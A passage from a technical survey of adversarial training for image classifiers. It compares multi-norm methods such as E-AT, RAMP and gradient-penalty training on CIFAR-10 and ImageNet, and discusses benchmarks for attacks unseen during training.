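| AVG | 66 | 479 | 84.2% | 40.6% | 40.1% |

After fine-tuning, E-AT, MSD and MAX differ in robustness by no more than the variation between random seeds, so E-AT is the obvious choice because it takes the least computation. After 80 epochs of training from scratch, MSD and MAX are about 1.5 points more robust than E-AT, but they take two to three times the computation.

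Three epochs of E-AT take eight minutes, while 80 epochs of MAX training take more than ten hours. However, the eight minutes don't include the original ℓ∞ training, which takes over three hours at 151 seconds per epoch. Fine-tuning therefore saves the most when someone has already published a robust network. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned an ordinary network for the same three epochs, its clean accuracy and union accuracy were both much lower than when they started from a robust one.

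The starting network matters too. E-AT reached 39.4% when it started from an ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 and 40.3% from an ℓ1-trained one. The ℓ∞ attack is the hardest of the three on CIFAR-10, so it helps to start with a network that already resists it.

Fine-tuning also makes it practical to use networks that would take a lot of compute to train from scratch against several norms. Croce and Hein took a large WideResNet that had 65.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks but 8.1% under ℓ1. Three epochs of E-AT raised its ℓ1 accuracy to 58.3% and its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2%, but lowered its ℓ∞ accuracy by 11.3 points. Training the same network only on ℓ1 attacks for three epochs gave 70.2% accuracy under ℓ1, so covering all the norms still means lower accuracy under individual ones.

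### One epoch on ImageNet

Croce and Hein were the first to report an ImageNet network robust to several norms. They fine-tuned published networks, each robust to one norm, for a single epoch with E-AT. DeiT-S and XCiT-S in the table are small vision transformers.

| Network and original training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 62.9% → 58.0% | 29.8% → 27.3% | 17.7% → 41.1% | 0.0% → 24.0% | 0.0% → 21.7% |
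| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 58.7% → 56.7% | 25.0% → 26.7% | 40.5% → 41.0% | 14.0% → 25.4% | 13.5% → 23.1% |
| DeiT-S, ℓ∞ | 66.4% → 62.6% | 35.6% → 32.2% | 40.1% → 46.1% | 3.1% → 24.8% | 3.1% → 23.6% |
| XCiT-S, ℓ∞ | 72.8% → 68.0% | 41.7% → 36.4% | 45.3% → 51.3% | 2.7% → 28.4% | 2.7% → 26.7% |

The first row is good evidence for the geometric argument. The network's ℓ2 accuracy more than doubled without training on any ℓ2 attacks, and ended slightly higher than the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy before fine-tuning (second row). Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 5 points across the table.

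On ImageNet, the ℓ1 attack is the hardest, and the ℓ2-trained ResNet-50, which already had some ℓ1 robustness, was the better starting point. The ℓ1 attack is also the slowest, because Croce and Hein gave it 15 steps instead of 5. An epoch took about 6 hours with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks, 20 hours with ℓ1 attacks and 13.5 hours with E-AT. At that rate, 100 epochs of E-AT from scratch would take eight weeks.

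SAT reached 19.4% and 21.1% union accuracy from the two ResNet-50s, about two percentage points below E-AT. It probably also took less time, since an epoch should have taken around 11 hours if SAT ran each attack on a third of the batches. Some of E-AT's lead may therefore come from the extra time it spends on ℓ1 attacks.

Drawing one norm per batch is also practical for full training runs. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses this procedure with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks for 100 epochs on ImageNet.

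### Keeping the robustness a network already has

Jiang and Singh found that an ℓ∞-trained network lost a substantial part of its ℓ∞ robustness within one epoch, whether it was fine-tuned on ℓ1 attacks alone or with E-AT. Their method, RAMP, is designed to limit this loss.

RAMP chooses two norms to train on. For each norm, it measures how accurate a network trained on that norm is under the same kind of attack, then picks the two norms with the lowest accuracies. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1, the same pair as in E-AT. With the ℓ2 radius at 1.5, they are ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and RAMP reached 37.3% union accuracy, compared with 25.5% for E-AT, but its clean accuracy was 9.8 points lower.

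RAMP then runs both attacks on every image and minimises

loss on the stronger attack + λ · KL(p∞ ‖ p₁)

where p∞ and p₁ are the class probabilities the network outputs for the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 versions of the image. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they diverge. RAMP applies it only to images that the network classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack. If there are two classes and the probabilities are (0.8, 0.2) under ℓ∞ and (0.4, 0.6) under ℓ1, the divergence is about 0.33. Training then pushes the ℓ1 prediction towards the correct ℓ∞ one.

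RAMP is also designed to recover some clean accuracy. In each epoch, it trains a copy of the network on clean images and compares the resulting weight changes with those from adversarial training, layer by layer. It mixes part of the clean change into the update if the two point in similar directions, and discards it if they point in opposing directions. This adds little time, since an epoch on clean images took 6 seconds on an A100 GPU, compared with 78 for ordinary adversarial training.

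| Network | E-AT, clean | E-AT, union | RAMP, clean | RAMP, union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.7% | 42.2% | 81.1% | 43.1% |
| Large WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 51.2% | 91.2% | 53.5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 58.0% | 21.7% | 54.8% | 21.9% |
| XCiT-S, ImageNet | 68.0% | 26.7% | 64.9% | 29.7% |

RAMP runs two attacks per batch, so an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 157 seconds, about twice E-AT's 78. MAX takes 219. The extra time isn't the only reason for RAMP's higher union accuracy, because E-AT gained little from longer training. On the ResNet-18, E-AT reached 43.2% union accuracy after 15 epochs of fine-tuning, while RAMP reached 43.6% after five.

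On ImageNet, the benefit depends heavily on the network. On XCiT-S, RAMP raised union accuracy by 3.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 3.1 points, which may be a worthwhile trade. On the ResNet-50, it raised union accuracy by only 0.2 points, lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, and took twice as much compute per epoch.

*S2O* (2026) extends Jiang and Singh's method with a penalty on the statistics of the weights and reports further gains on CIFAR-10. The gains are at two less common sets of radii, one with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and the other with an ℓ2 radius of 1.5.

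### Single-step attacks on several norms

Training can use both fewer attacks and shorter ones. MAX training with a single step per norm would take 8 passes per batch instead of 62, and drawing one single-step attack per batch would take 4.

In *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓ_p Threat Models*, Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022) trained networks against all three norms using only single-step attacks. They report that their method, NCAT, matched or improved on the worst-case accuracy of existing methods. They also trained the first network made robust to ℓ1 attacks with only single-step training. The ℓ1 norm is a demanding test of such training, since even networks trained with multi-step ℓ1 attacks had been prone to gradient masking.

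Their approach depends on choosing the right training objective. Sriramanan's earlier single-step method, NuAT, is an example of how an objective can help. It adds this penalty to the loss on clean images:

λ · ‖f(x_adv) − f(x)‖*

Here f(x) and f(x_adv) are the network's outputs for a whole batch of clean and attacked images, so their difference is a matrix with one row per image. The nuclear norm ‖·‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values. If the attack changes the outputs for two images by (1, 0) and (1, 0), the penalty before scaling is 1.41. If the changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), it is 2, so equally large changes are penalized more when they point in different directions.

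The right value of λ seems to depend on the number of classes. Teymourian and colleagues found that the usual setting of 4 worked for datasets with about ten classes, but training collapsed on datasets with more classes, so they lowered λ to 1. This collapse and NuAT's poor results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are reasons to test any related method on a smaller dataset with many classes before training on ImageNet.

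### Combining separately trained networks

Another approach gives each norm its own network and merges them. In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues train one network on ℓ∞ attacks and another on ℓ2 attacks, and sometimes a third on clean images. A further set of weights keeps a running average of theirs:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × (γ₁θ₁ + γ₂θ₂)

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two networks, and γ₁ and γ₂ set their shares. For the first 75 of 120 epochs, the networks train separately. After that, each restarts from the average every five epochs, which stops them from drifting too far apart to combine. The final model is a single network of the usual size.

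This doesn't save any computation over AVG training with the same two attacks, because each network runs its own attack on every batch. It might be easier to spread over several machines, since the networks only have to exchange weights occasionally.

On CIFAR-10, the merged ResNet-18 had 46.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 65.1% under ℓ2, compared with 39.5% and 61.3% for AVG training. The gains over ordinary ℓ∞ training were much smaller on ImageNet. A merged ResNet-50 scored 35.9% under ℓ∞ and 59.0% under ℓ2, while the ordinary one scored 35.0% and 57.3%.

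These results are not comparable with those of E-AT or RAMP. Wang and colleagues define union accuracy as the average of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 scores. This average is 47.4% for the merged ResNet-50, but the model can have classified at most 35.9% of images correctly under both attacks. Wang and colleagues also run no ℓ1 attacks, and their ImageNet ℓ2 radius is 64/255, about an eighth of the usual 2.

Their comparison with E-AT also looks unreliable. They report 72.7% clean accuracy and 35.0% ℓ∞ accuracy for an E-AT ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein reported 81.9% and 43.0% at the same radius. A difference this large suggests a problem with the training settings.

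*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) keeps several networks instead of merging them. It builds on mode connectivity, the finding that a path of low loss often connects the weights of two trained networks. It uses networks from along such a path as experts and routes each image among them based on the image itself. On 100 ImageNet classes, it reached 39.7% union accuracy under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 35.8% for MSD. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 18.2% and 15.2%.

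### One network for a range of radii

A list of attacks can also grow because it contains several strengths of the same attack. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* proposes a network that takes the attack radius as a second input. A small added module turns the radius ε into a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel of the network's internal features F(x):

(1 + Γ(ε)) · F(x) + B(ε)

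The training procedure samples ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 8/255, with extra weight on 0, so one training run can replace five. The module adds only 4.6% to the parameters and 0.09% to the computation. The table compares this network's accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with that of five ResNet-18s, each trained at the radius used to test it.

| Test radius | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
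| Five separate networks | 95.1% | 86.8% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 43.1% |
| One network, told the radius | 93.9% | 87.5% | 80.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |
| One network, always told 8/255 | 87.4% | 83.7% | 79.6% | 69.8% | 45.2% |

The middle row assumes that the defender knows how strong the attack is, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. The last row is more realistic. Its clean accuracy is 6.4 points lower, but still higher than the 84.1% of the network trained only at 8/255.

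Results were weaker on larger images with more classes. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet of this kind had 21.8% accuracy at 8/255 even when given the radius, compared with 39.6% for one trained only at that radius. The method also covers only ℓ∞ attacks, so it complements multi-norm training but can't replace it.

### The best ImageNet result so far

In 2024, Jiang and Singh reached a union accuracy of 29.7% with XCiT-S, which appears to be the highest yet published on the full ImageNet dataset at the usual radii. This is low compared with the 71% that AdvXL reached under ℓ∞ attacks alone, but the two networks differ greatly in size and training data.

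An obvious next experiment is to fine-tune an AdvXL network for one epoch with E-AT or RAMP, since more robust starting networks have generally ended with higher union accuracy. Croce and Hein fine-tuned five ℓ∞-trained networks on CIFAR-10, and final union accuracy rose from 43.4% to 51.2% in the same order as initial ℓ∞ accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 65.6%. An epoch on a billion-parameter transformer would be expensive for a university, but would take far less computation than training one against several norms from scratch.

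## Can a smoothness penalty replace the training attack?

For ℓ∞ attacks, a smoothness penalty can nearly replace the training attack. On ImageNet, a network trained with a penalty on its input gradient had 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 56.1% for one trained with three-step PGD. Training with the penalty took 63% as long per batch as PGD training. In principle, such a penalty could also cover several norms with almost no extra computation, but the ImageNet experiments tested only ℓ∞ attacks.

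### From the attack to a penalty

Over a short enough distance, the loss changes almost in a straight line. If g is the input gradient at image x, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

Under an ℓ∞ limit, FGSM finds the worst case for such a straight line by moving each number by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. The i-th number then adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, so the worst loss in the ball is about

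L(x) + ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|) = L(x) + ε‖g‖₁

Training can skip the attack and minimise the right-hand side directly, by adding ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient to the ordinary loss.

In the earlier two-pixel example, the loss is 0.50, the gradient is (1.0, −0.3) and the radius is 0.10. The formula predicts a worst loss of 0.50 + 0.10 × 1.3 = 0.63, and the true worst loss is 0.67. The two values are close partly by luck, because 0.63 is the predicted loss at (0.60, 0.30), where the actual loss is only 0.53.

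### Each attack norm needs a different penalty

By the same reasoning, the best ℓ2 attack raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₂. The best ℓ1 attack changes only the input value with the largest gradient and raises the loss by about ε‖g‖∞. The norm in the penalty is the dual of the norm that limits the attack.

The choice matters a great deal, as the table shows for two gradients with an ℓ1 norm of 1 at the customary CIFAR-10 radii. One gradient is spread evenly over all 3,072 input values, and the other is spread evenly over only 12.

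| Attack | Penalty | Rise in loss, spread gradient | Rise in loss, concentrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 8/255 | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2, radius 0.5 | ε‖g‖₂ | 0.009 | 0.144 |
| ℓ1, radius 12 | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.004 | 1.000 |

The ℓ∞ penalty is the same for both gradients, but the ℓ1 attack does 256 times as much damage when the gradient is concentrated. A network trained with the ℓ∞ penalty could therefore remain very vulnerable to ℓ1 attacks.

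A penalty for all three norms could use the largest of the three products. For the gradient (3, 1) in the earlier example of multi steepest descent, the products are 0.80, 0.79 and 0.90, the same increases that the attack got from three separate steps. One gradient is enough to compute all three products, so a penalty for three norms would take the same number of passes as a penalty for one.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, trained separate networks with the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 penalties. Combining the penalties in one network would need its own experiments, and it still wouldn't cover attacks that warp or recolour the image.

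### Computing the penalty

Lowering the penalty during training requires computing how the input gradient changes with each weight. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in 1991, does this by differentiating twice. One forward and one backward pass compute the loss and the input gradient. The program then differentiates through both passes as a single calculation. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count 5 passes per batch in total, compared with 4 for single-step adversarial training and 8 for three-step PGD.

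Finlay and Oberman found double backpropagation too slow for large networks, so they estimated the gradient's size from two nearby losses:

1. Compute the input gradient and rescale it to a direction d of length 1.
2. Move the image a short distance h along d.
3. Use (L(x + hd) − L(x)) / h as the estimate of the gradient's ℓ2 norm.

The program treats d as fixed, so ordinary backpropagation is enough for the weight update. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

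For ℓ∞ attacks, the smoothness penalty moves the image in the same direction as FGSM, but much less far. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the paper's setting of h = 0.01 changes each color value in a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.05/255, whereas the FGSM step is 8/255.

Finlay and Oberman penalise the squared norm of the gradient, ‖g‖². This corresponds to an attacker who can make a change of any size t but has t²/(2δ) subtracted from the gain, where δ is now a constant. The attacker's net gain, t‖g‖ − t²/(2δ), is greatest at t = δ‖g‖, where it equals δ‖g‖²/2.

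They tested their CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images, using the most successful of four attacks on each image.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 2/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| Seven-step PGD at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| ℓ∞ penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

The penalty did better on clean images and at the small radius but was 13 points worse at 8/255. All the robust accuracies are probably too high, because the tests predate AutoAttack.

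On ImageNet, Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 with the ℓ2 penalty in 34 hours on four consumer GPUs, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. The correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 47% of images under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2/255, and for 4% at radius 8/255. They lacked the computing resources to train a multi-step PGD network for comparison.

### When the straight line is wrong

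Finlay and Oberman also describe when a small gradient is enough for robustness. Let ω(ε) be the most by which the loss can exceed the straight-line prediction for any change of size up to ε. Then

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε‖g‖ + ω(ε)

where ‖g‖ is the dual norm. In the two-pixel example, the loss departs from the straight line by 10 × δ₁ × δ₂, which is at most 0.10. The bound is therefore 0.63 + 0.10 = 0.73, safely above the true maximum of 0.67.

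If the loss measures the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, the prediction can change only if the loss passes a fixed threshold. The image is safe if the right-hand side stays below that threshold. A robust network must therefore have a clean loss well below the threshold and a small ω(ε), as well as a small gradient.

Some defences reduce the gradient without meeting the other two conditions. Dividing all of a network's logits by 100 shrinks their gradients by a factor of 100, but it shrinks the gaps between the logits by the same factor, so the same adversarial examples still work. A network's loss surface can also be flat at the image and rise steeply just beside it, which makes ω(ε) large.

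Two other penalties target this second problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, penalise the change in the input gradient over a short move:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²

where z points along the sign of the gradient. In the two-pixel example, a move of 0.06 per pixel changes the gradient from (1.0, −0.3) to (0.4, 0.3), so the penalty is 0.72. GradAlign, described earlier, penalises only a change in the gradient's direction, whereas this also penalises a change in its length.

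Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the largest departure from the straight line anywhere in the ball:

max over δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · g|

In the example this is 0.10. Finding the maximum takes another inner search, so the method doesn't eliminate the attack. Johnson and Rim (2026) note in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* that the penalty instead allows fewer PGD steps.

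### Results on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues went back to the plain gradient penalty in 2024 and tried it on a modern transformer. They trained a Swin-B on 224×224 ImageNet images by minimising

0.8 × L(x) + 1.2 × (ε/σ) × ‖g‖₁

where ε is 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts it to the scale on which the network receives its pixels. Both robust networks in the table started from the same kind of pretrained network and trained for 100 epochs.

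| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Three-step PGD | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The penalty took 1.85 seconds per batch, which would shorten the week-long PGD run to about four and a half days. The difference in robustness is 4.5 points at 4/255 but only 0.4 at 1/255. This gap might be larger at the small radii if the PGD network had also trained at those radii. A stronger penalty raised accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

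The remaining gap probably comes from curvature away from the clean image. The two robust networks had almost the same gradient size and curvature at clean images, but curvature rose much more sharply in the penalty-trained network along the path towards an adversarial example, and its loss soon exceeded that of the PGD-trained network. The penalty flattens the loss surface at the image, while PGD training also samples points further away.

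Computing the penalty on noisy or attacked images helped a little. Ten more epochs with random noise added to the images raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.7% to 52.0%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the PGD-trained network for one epoch with the penalty computed on attacked images, and its accuracy rose from 56.1% to 56.5%.

Single-step training is the obvious alternative because it takes one fewer pass than the gradient penalty. Random-start FGSM training of the same Swin-B collapsed after about 43 epochs, and just before the collapse the network was still 0.8 points less robust than the one trained with the penalty. By epoch 57, it had 52% accuracy under FGSM and less than 10% under 100-step PGD. The penalty-trained network never collapsed. Methods such as N-FGSM might have prevented the collapse, but the comparison doesn't include them.

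On CIFAR-10, the case for the penalty is weaker. A small ResNet trained with the penalty reached 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 42.1% when trained with three-step PGD, although the penalty gave 7.9 points higher clean accuracy. N-FGSM, a single-step method, reached 47.8% in Pan and Yao's benchmark. The training recipes differ, but single-step training looks like the better choice for small images.

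### Why earlier attempts failed

Researchers had tried gradient penalties for years without matching adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suspected that the activation function was the cause. ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1, and the input gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. These jumps can easily disrupt gradient descent on the penalty, which relies on the input gradient changing smoothly.

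To test this, they replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, which have a similar shape but no corner. The swap cut accuracy to 0%, so they fine-tuned each network for three epochs to recover it. They fine-tuned the ReLU version in the same way, then trained all the networks on ImageNet for 50 epochs.

| Activation | Penalty, clean | Penalty, AutoAttack | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack |
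|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GELU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smooth activations raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty, but by only 1 or 2 points with PGD training. Since the networks were otherwise the same, this is strong evidence that ReLU was a major cause of the earlier failures. The result also means the method doesn't need a transformer. A defender with a ReLU network can replace the activations and recover the lost accuracy in a few epochs of training.

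ReLU may not be the only cause. Training also failed with smooth activations if the optimiser didn't adapt its step sizes or if the learning rate was too high at the start, when the gradient norm changes drastically. Finlay and Oberman did get some robustness from ReLU networks. Their estimate may have helped because it compares the loss at two points, so it can reflect a change of slope between them.

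### Pointing the gradient at edges

Robust networks also differ from ordinary ones in where their input gradients are large. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the gradient at each pixel with the strength of the edges there, measured from local changes in brightness. The correlation, on a logarithmic scale, was −0.45 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.56 for both robust ones. The robust networks were most sensitive along edges and the ordinary network in flat regions.

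They then trained a network to have this pattern, without penalising the gradient's size. The extra loss term rewards a high cosine similarity between the image's edge map and the input gradient of one class's logit. They draw this class at random for each image, favouring classes to which the network assigns high probability.

After 128 epochs, the network had 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robustness of PGD training. The training rule specifies where the network should be sensitive but doesn't directly limit how sensitive it is, although training could have reduced its sensitivity indirectly.

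The result depends on which gradient the rule uses. Aligning the gradient of the loss failed because the similarity stayed at zero for 27 epochs. Aligning the absolute values of the class gradient produced convincing edge maps but no robustness, because the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel. A network can therefore have gradients that look sensible to a person without being robust.

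### Does the penalty only mask the gradients?

A method that trains for small gradients could simply leave gradient-based attacks with nothing to follow. If so, attacks that don't depend on the network's own gradients should do better than those that do. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks on the penalty-trained Swin-B at 4/255:

- AutoAttack already includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Adding further attacks with different losses lowered accuracy by only 0.08 points.
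- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy by 0.02 points, so the attacks had already converged.
- Adversarial examples made on the PGD-trained network left 63.6% accuracy, while 100-step PGD on the network itself left 54%. With masked gradients, the borrowed examples would probably have been the more effective ones.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew, as it should when an attacker can change the image completely.

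Together these make masking unlikely under ℓ∞ attacks. The experiments did not include ℓ2 or ℓ1 attacks, warping, recolouring, stickers or weather, so they provide no evidence about those. The ℓ1 attack is the most important omission, because the ℓ∞ penalty does little to limit concentrated gradients.

### Penalties that use the distribution of images

Four papers from 2026 try other ways to make networks smooth or avoid training attacks, but none tests images larger than 64×64.

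Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, penalise some directions more than others. Their penalty is the average of

(Δf + s · ∇f)²

Here f measures how close the network is to choosing a wrong class. The vector s, called the score, points in the direction that makes an image more typical of the training data, and Δf, the sum of f's second derivatives, measures its curvature. The second term discourages the prediction from changing as an image becomes more or less typical. Kozyra and Reinert take the score from a pretrained diffusion model, a type of image generator.

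Adding the smoothness penalty TASER to five versions of adversarial training on 32×32 CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy, averaged over AutoAttack and a gradient-free attack at 8/255, by 6.3 points. Training took 17% to 27% longer. With TASER but no training attack, accuracy under AutoAttack was only 10.6%, so the penalty supplements the training attack but does not replace it.

All five experiments left out the random crops and flips that most image training uses. Kozyra and Reinert tested its effect with TRADES:

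| Augmentation | AutoAttack, TRADES alone | AutoAttack, with TASER | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% | −1.3 points |
| Flips | 28.7% | 30.0% | −6.9 points |
| Crops and flips | 34.4% | 25.7% | −12.2 points |

Crops and flips alone gave better results than TASER did in any of the experiments, and they take almost no computation. The diffusion model may give unsuitable scores for cropped images, which might explain the reversal, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. For now, TASER is hard to recommend for a normal training run.

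### Limiting sensitivity layer by layer

A gradient penalty only encourages smoothness near the training images. Some networks instead limit the Lipschitz constant of every layer by design. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network. This gives certified robustness, a proof that no change within some radius alters the prediction.

Johnson and Rim explain that multiplying the limits for each layer usually overstates the whole network's sensitivity. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can double a change, so the product of the limits is 4. But together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true limit is 1. Restricting each layer separately therefore rules out many networks that would be smooth enough, which can reduce accuracy.

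*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses a looser constraint. Its network turns each image into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, which a simple classifier then uses. If the classifier resists changes of size ε in the embedding and the network stretches distances by at most L, the whole system resists changes of size ε/L in the image. To encourage the network to stay within that limit, the method adds random noise to each training image and penalises the network when the embedding moves too far. This requires no attack or input gradient.

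The method worked best on 28×28 MNIST digits. The best network there kept 53% accuracy under PGD at a radius of 0.20, while ordinary networks fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still exceeded the limit, and the average stretch was 2.5 times the target. On ImageNette at 64×64, the penalty lowered the clean accuracy of a standard classifier from 73.2% to 65.2%.

Random noise also gives a poor estimate of the worst case. For a linear map from 3,072 inputs to the 64-number embedding used for CIFAR-10, the largest stretch is at least about seven times the typical stretch in a random direction. A network could satisfy the limit on almost every random sample and still exceed it in the direction an attacker would choose, so ε/L is not a certified radius here.

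### Training without attacks or input gradients

Johnson and Rim's own method avoids input gradients. They write ReLU as the removal of a single direction. For the list z = (3, −4, −3), that direction is v = (0, −0.8, −0.6), which has length 1. Subtracting the part of z along v gives (3, 0, 0), which is ReLU's output. Each hidden layer supplies one such direction, which is multiplied by the earlier layers' weights to give a pattern of pixels. Training then penalises the network's response to these few patterns.

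The patterns capture much of what attackers use. On MNIST, removing them from adversarial perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. Computing the penalty takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. The resulting networks matched 40-step PGD training for perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.2% of the image's, and matched three-step training up to 2%, but did worse on larger perturbations. Johnson and Rim tested only MNIST and make no claim about larger images.

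In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) replace a network's ordinary units with coupled oscillators, which pull their neighbours towards a common rhythm. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then trains on labelled images in the usual way. They report 76.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 50.4% on CIFAR-100 under a version of AutoAttack designed for networks with random components. The CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the 73.7% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached using more than 10²¹ FLOPs.

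However, adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 cut the oscillator network's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 70.6%. A direct attack has full access to the network and should do more damage than examples made on another network, so this is a warning sign of gradient masking. The true robust accuracy is at most 70.6% and could be much lower. The robustness is also fragile, since changing the oscillators from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy from 86.8% to 92.1% but cut accuracy under attack to 0.03%.

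## What can be done about attacks that were unknown at training time?

A defender can deal with unknown attacks by training once for broad robustness, or by updating the network whenever a new attack appears. Broad training raises average accuracy against unseen attacks, but in a 2022 comparison on eight unseen attacks, the best network had a union accuracy of only 15.9%. Updating is possible only after someone has described the attack. Each update takes about three hours on CIFAR-10, and in one experiment three updates gave higher union accuracy than training against all the attacks from scratch.

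Attacks that were unknown at training time already occur outside research. Kang and colleagues give the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads.

### Testing with held-out attacks

Kang and colleagues built a test called ImageNet-UA in 2019 to measure robustness to unforeseen attacks. It uses six attacks: ℓ1 noise, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and Gabor noise, which covers parts of the image with a wavy texture. Developers may train on any other attack. The test runs each attack at six strengths on 100 ImageNet classes and gives the model a score for each attack A:

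UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from training on A)

As in MultiRobustBench, a score of 50 means that a model is half as accurate under an attack as a standard network trained on that attack. The standard network here is a ResNet-50. The overall score, mUAR, is the mean of the scores for the six attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | mUAR |
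|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, radius 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, radius 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, radius 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together (MAX) | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Training on stronger ℓ∞ attacks raised the ℓ∞ score but lowered the mUAR by more than ten points, so anyone testing with ℓ∞ attacks alone would have chosen the wrong network. ℓ2 training did better and substantially improved the score against every held-out attack except fog, but it used a radius almost five times the usual one and lowered clean accuracy by ten points. Adding ℓ∞ attacks doubled the compute and raised the best mUAR by only 0.2.

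Some protection is possible without adversarial training. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, raised the mUAR of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved clean accuracy. Pretraining a larger network on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. Even mild adversarial training did much better, with ℓ∞ training at a radius of 1/255 reaching 30.7 while lowering clean accuracy by only half a point.

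Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) expanded ImageNet-UA with eighteen new attacks. The experiments below use eight core attacks from this version, including Wood, Glitch and Kaleidoscope.

### Training once for broad robustness

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi proposed in 2021, is meant to cover many attacks with one threat model. It allows any change that keeps the image close to the original under LPIPS, a learned measure of visual similarity. LPIPS runs both images through a trained network and compares their internal activations, so it tracks human judgements of similarity better than an ℓp norm does. A small warp and a small colour shift can fall within the same limit. Training is slow, however. In the coreset experiments described earlier, full perceptual training on just 12 ImageNet classes took about 94 hours.

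Variation regularisation keeps an ordinary training attack and adds a penalty. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal introduced it in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022). The penalty is

λ · average over images of max over x′, x″ ∈ C of ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖₂

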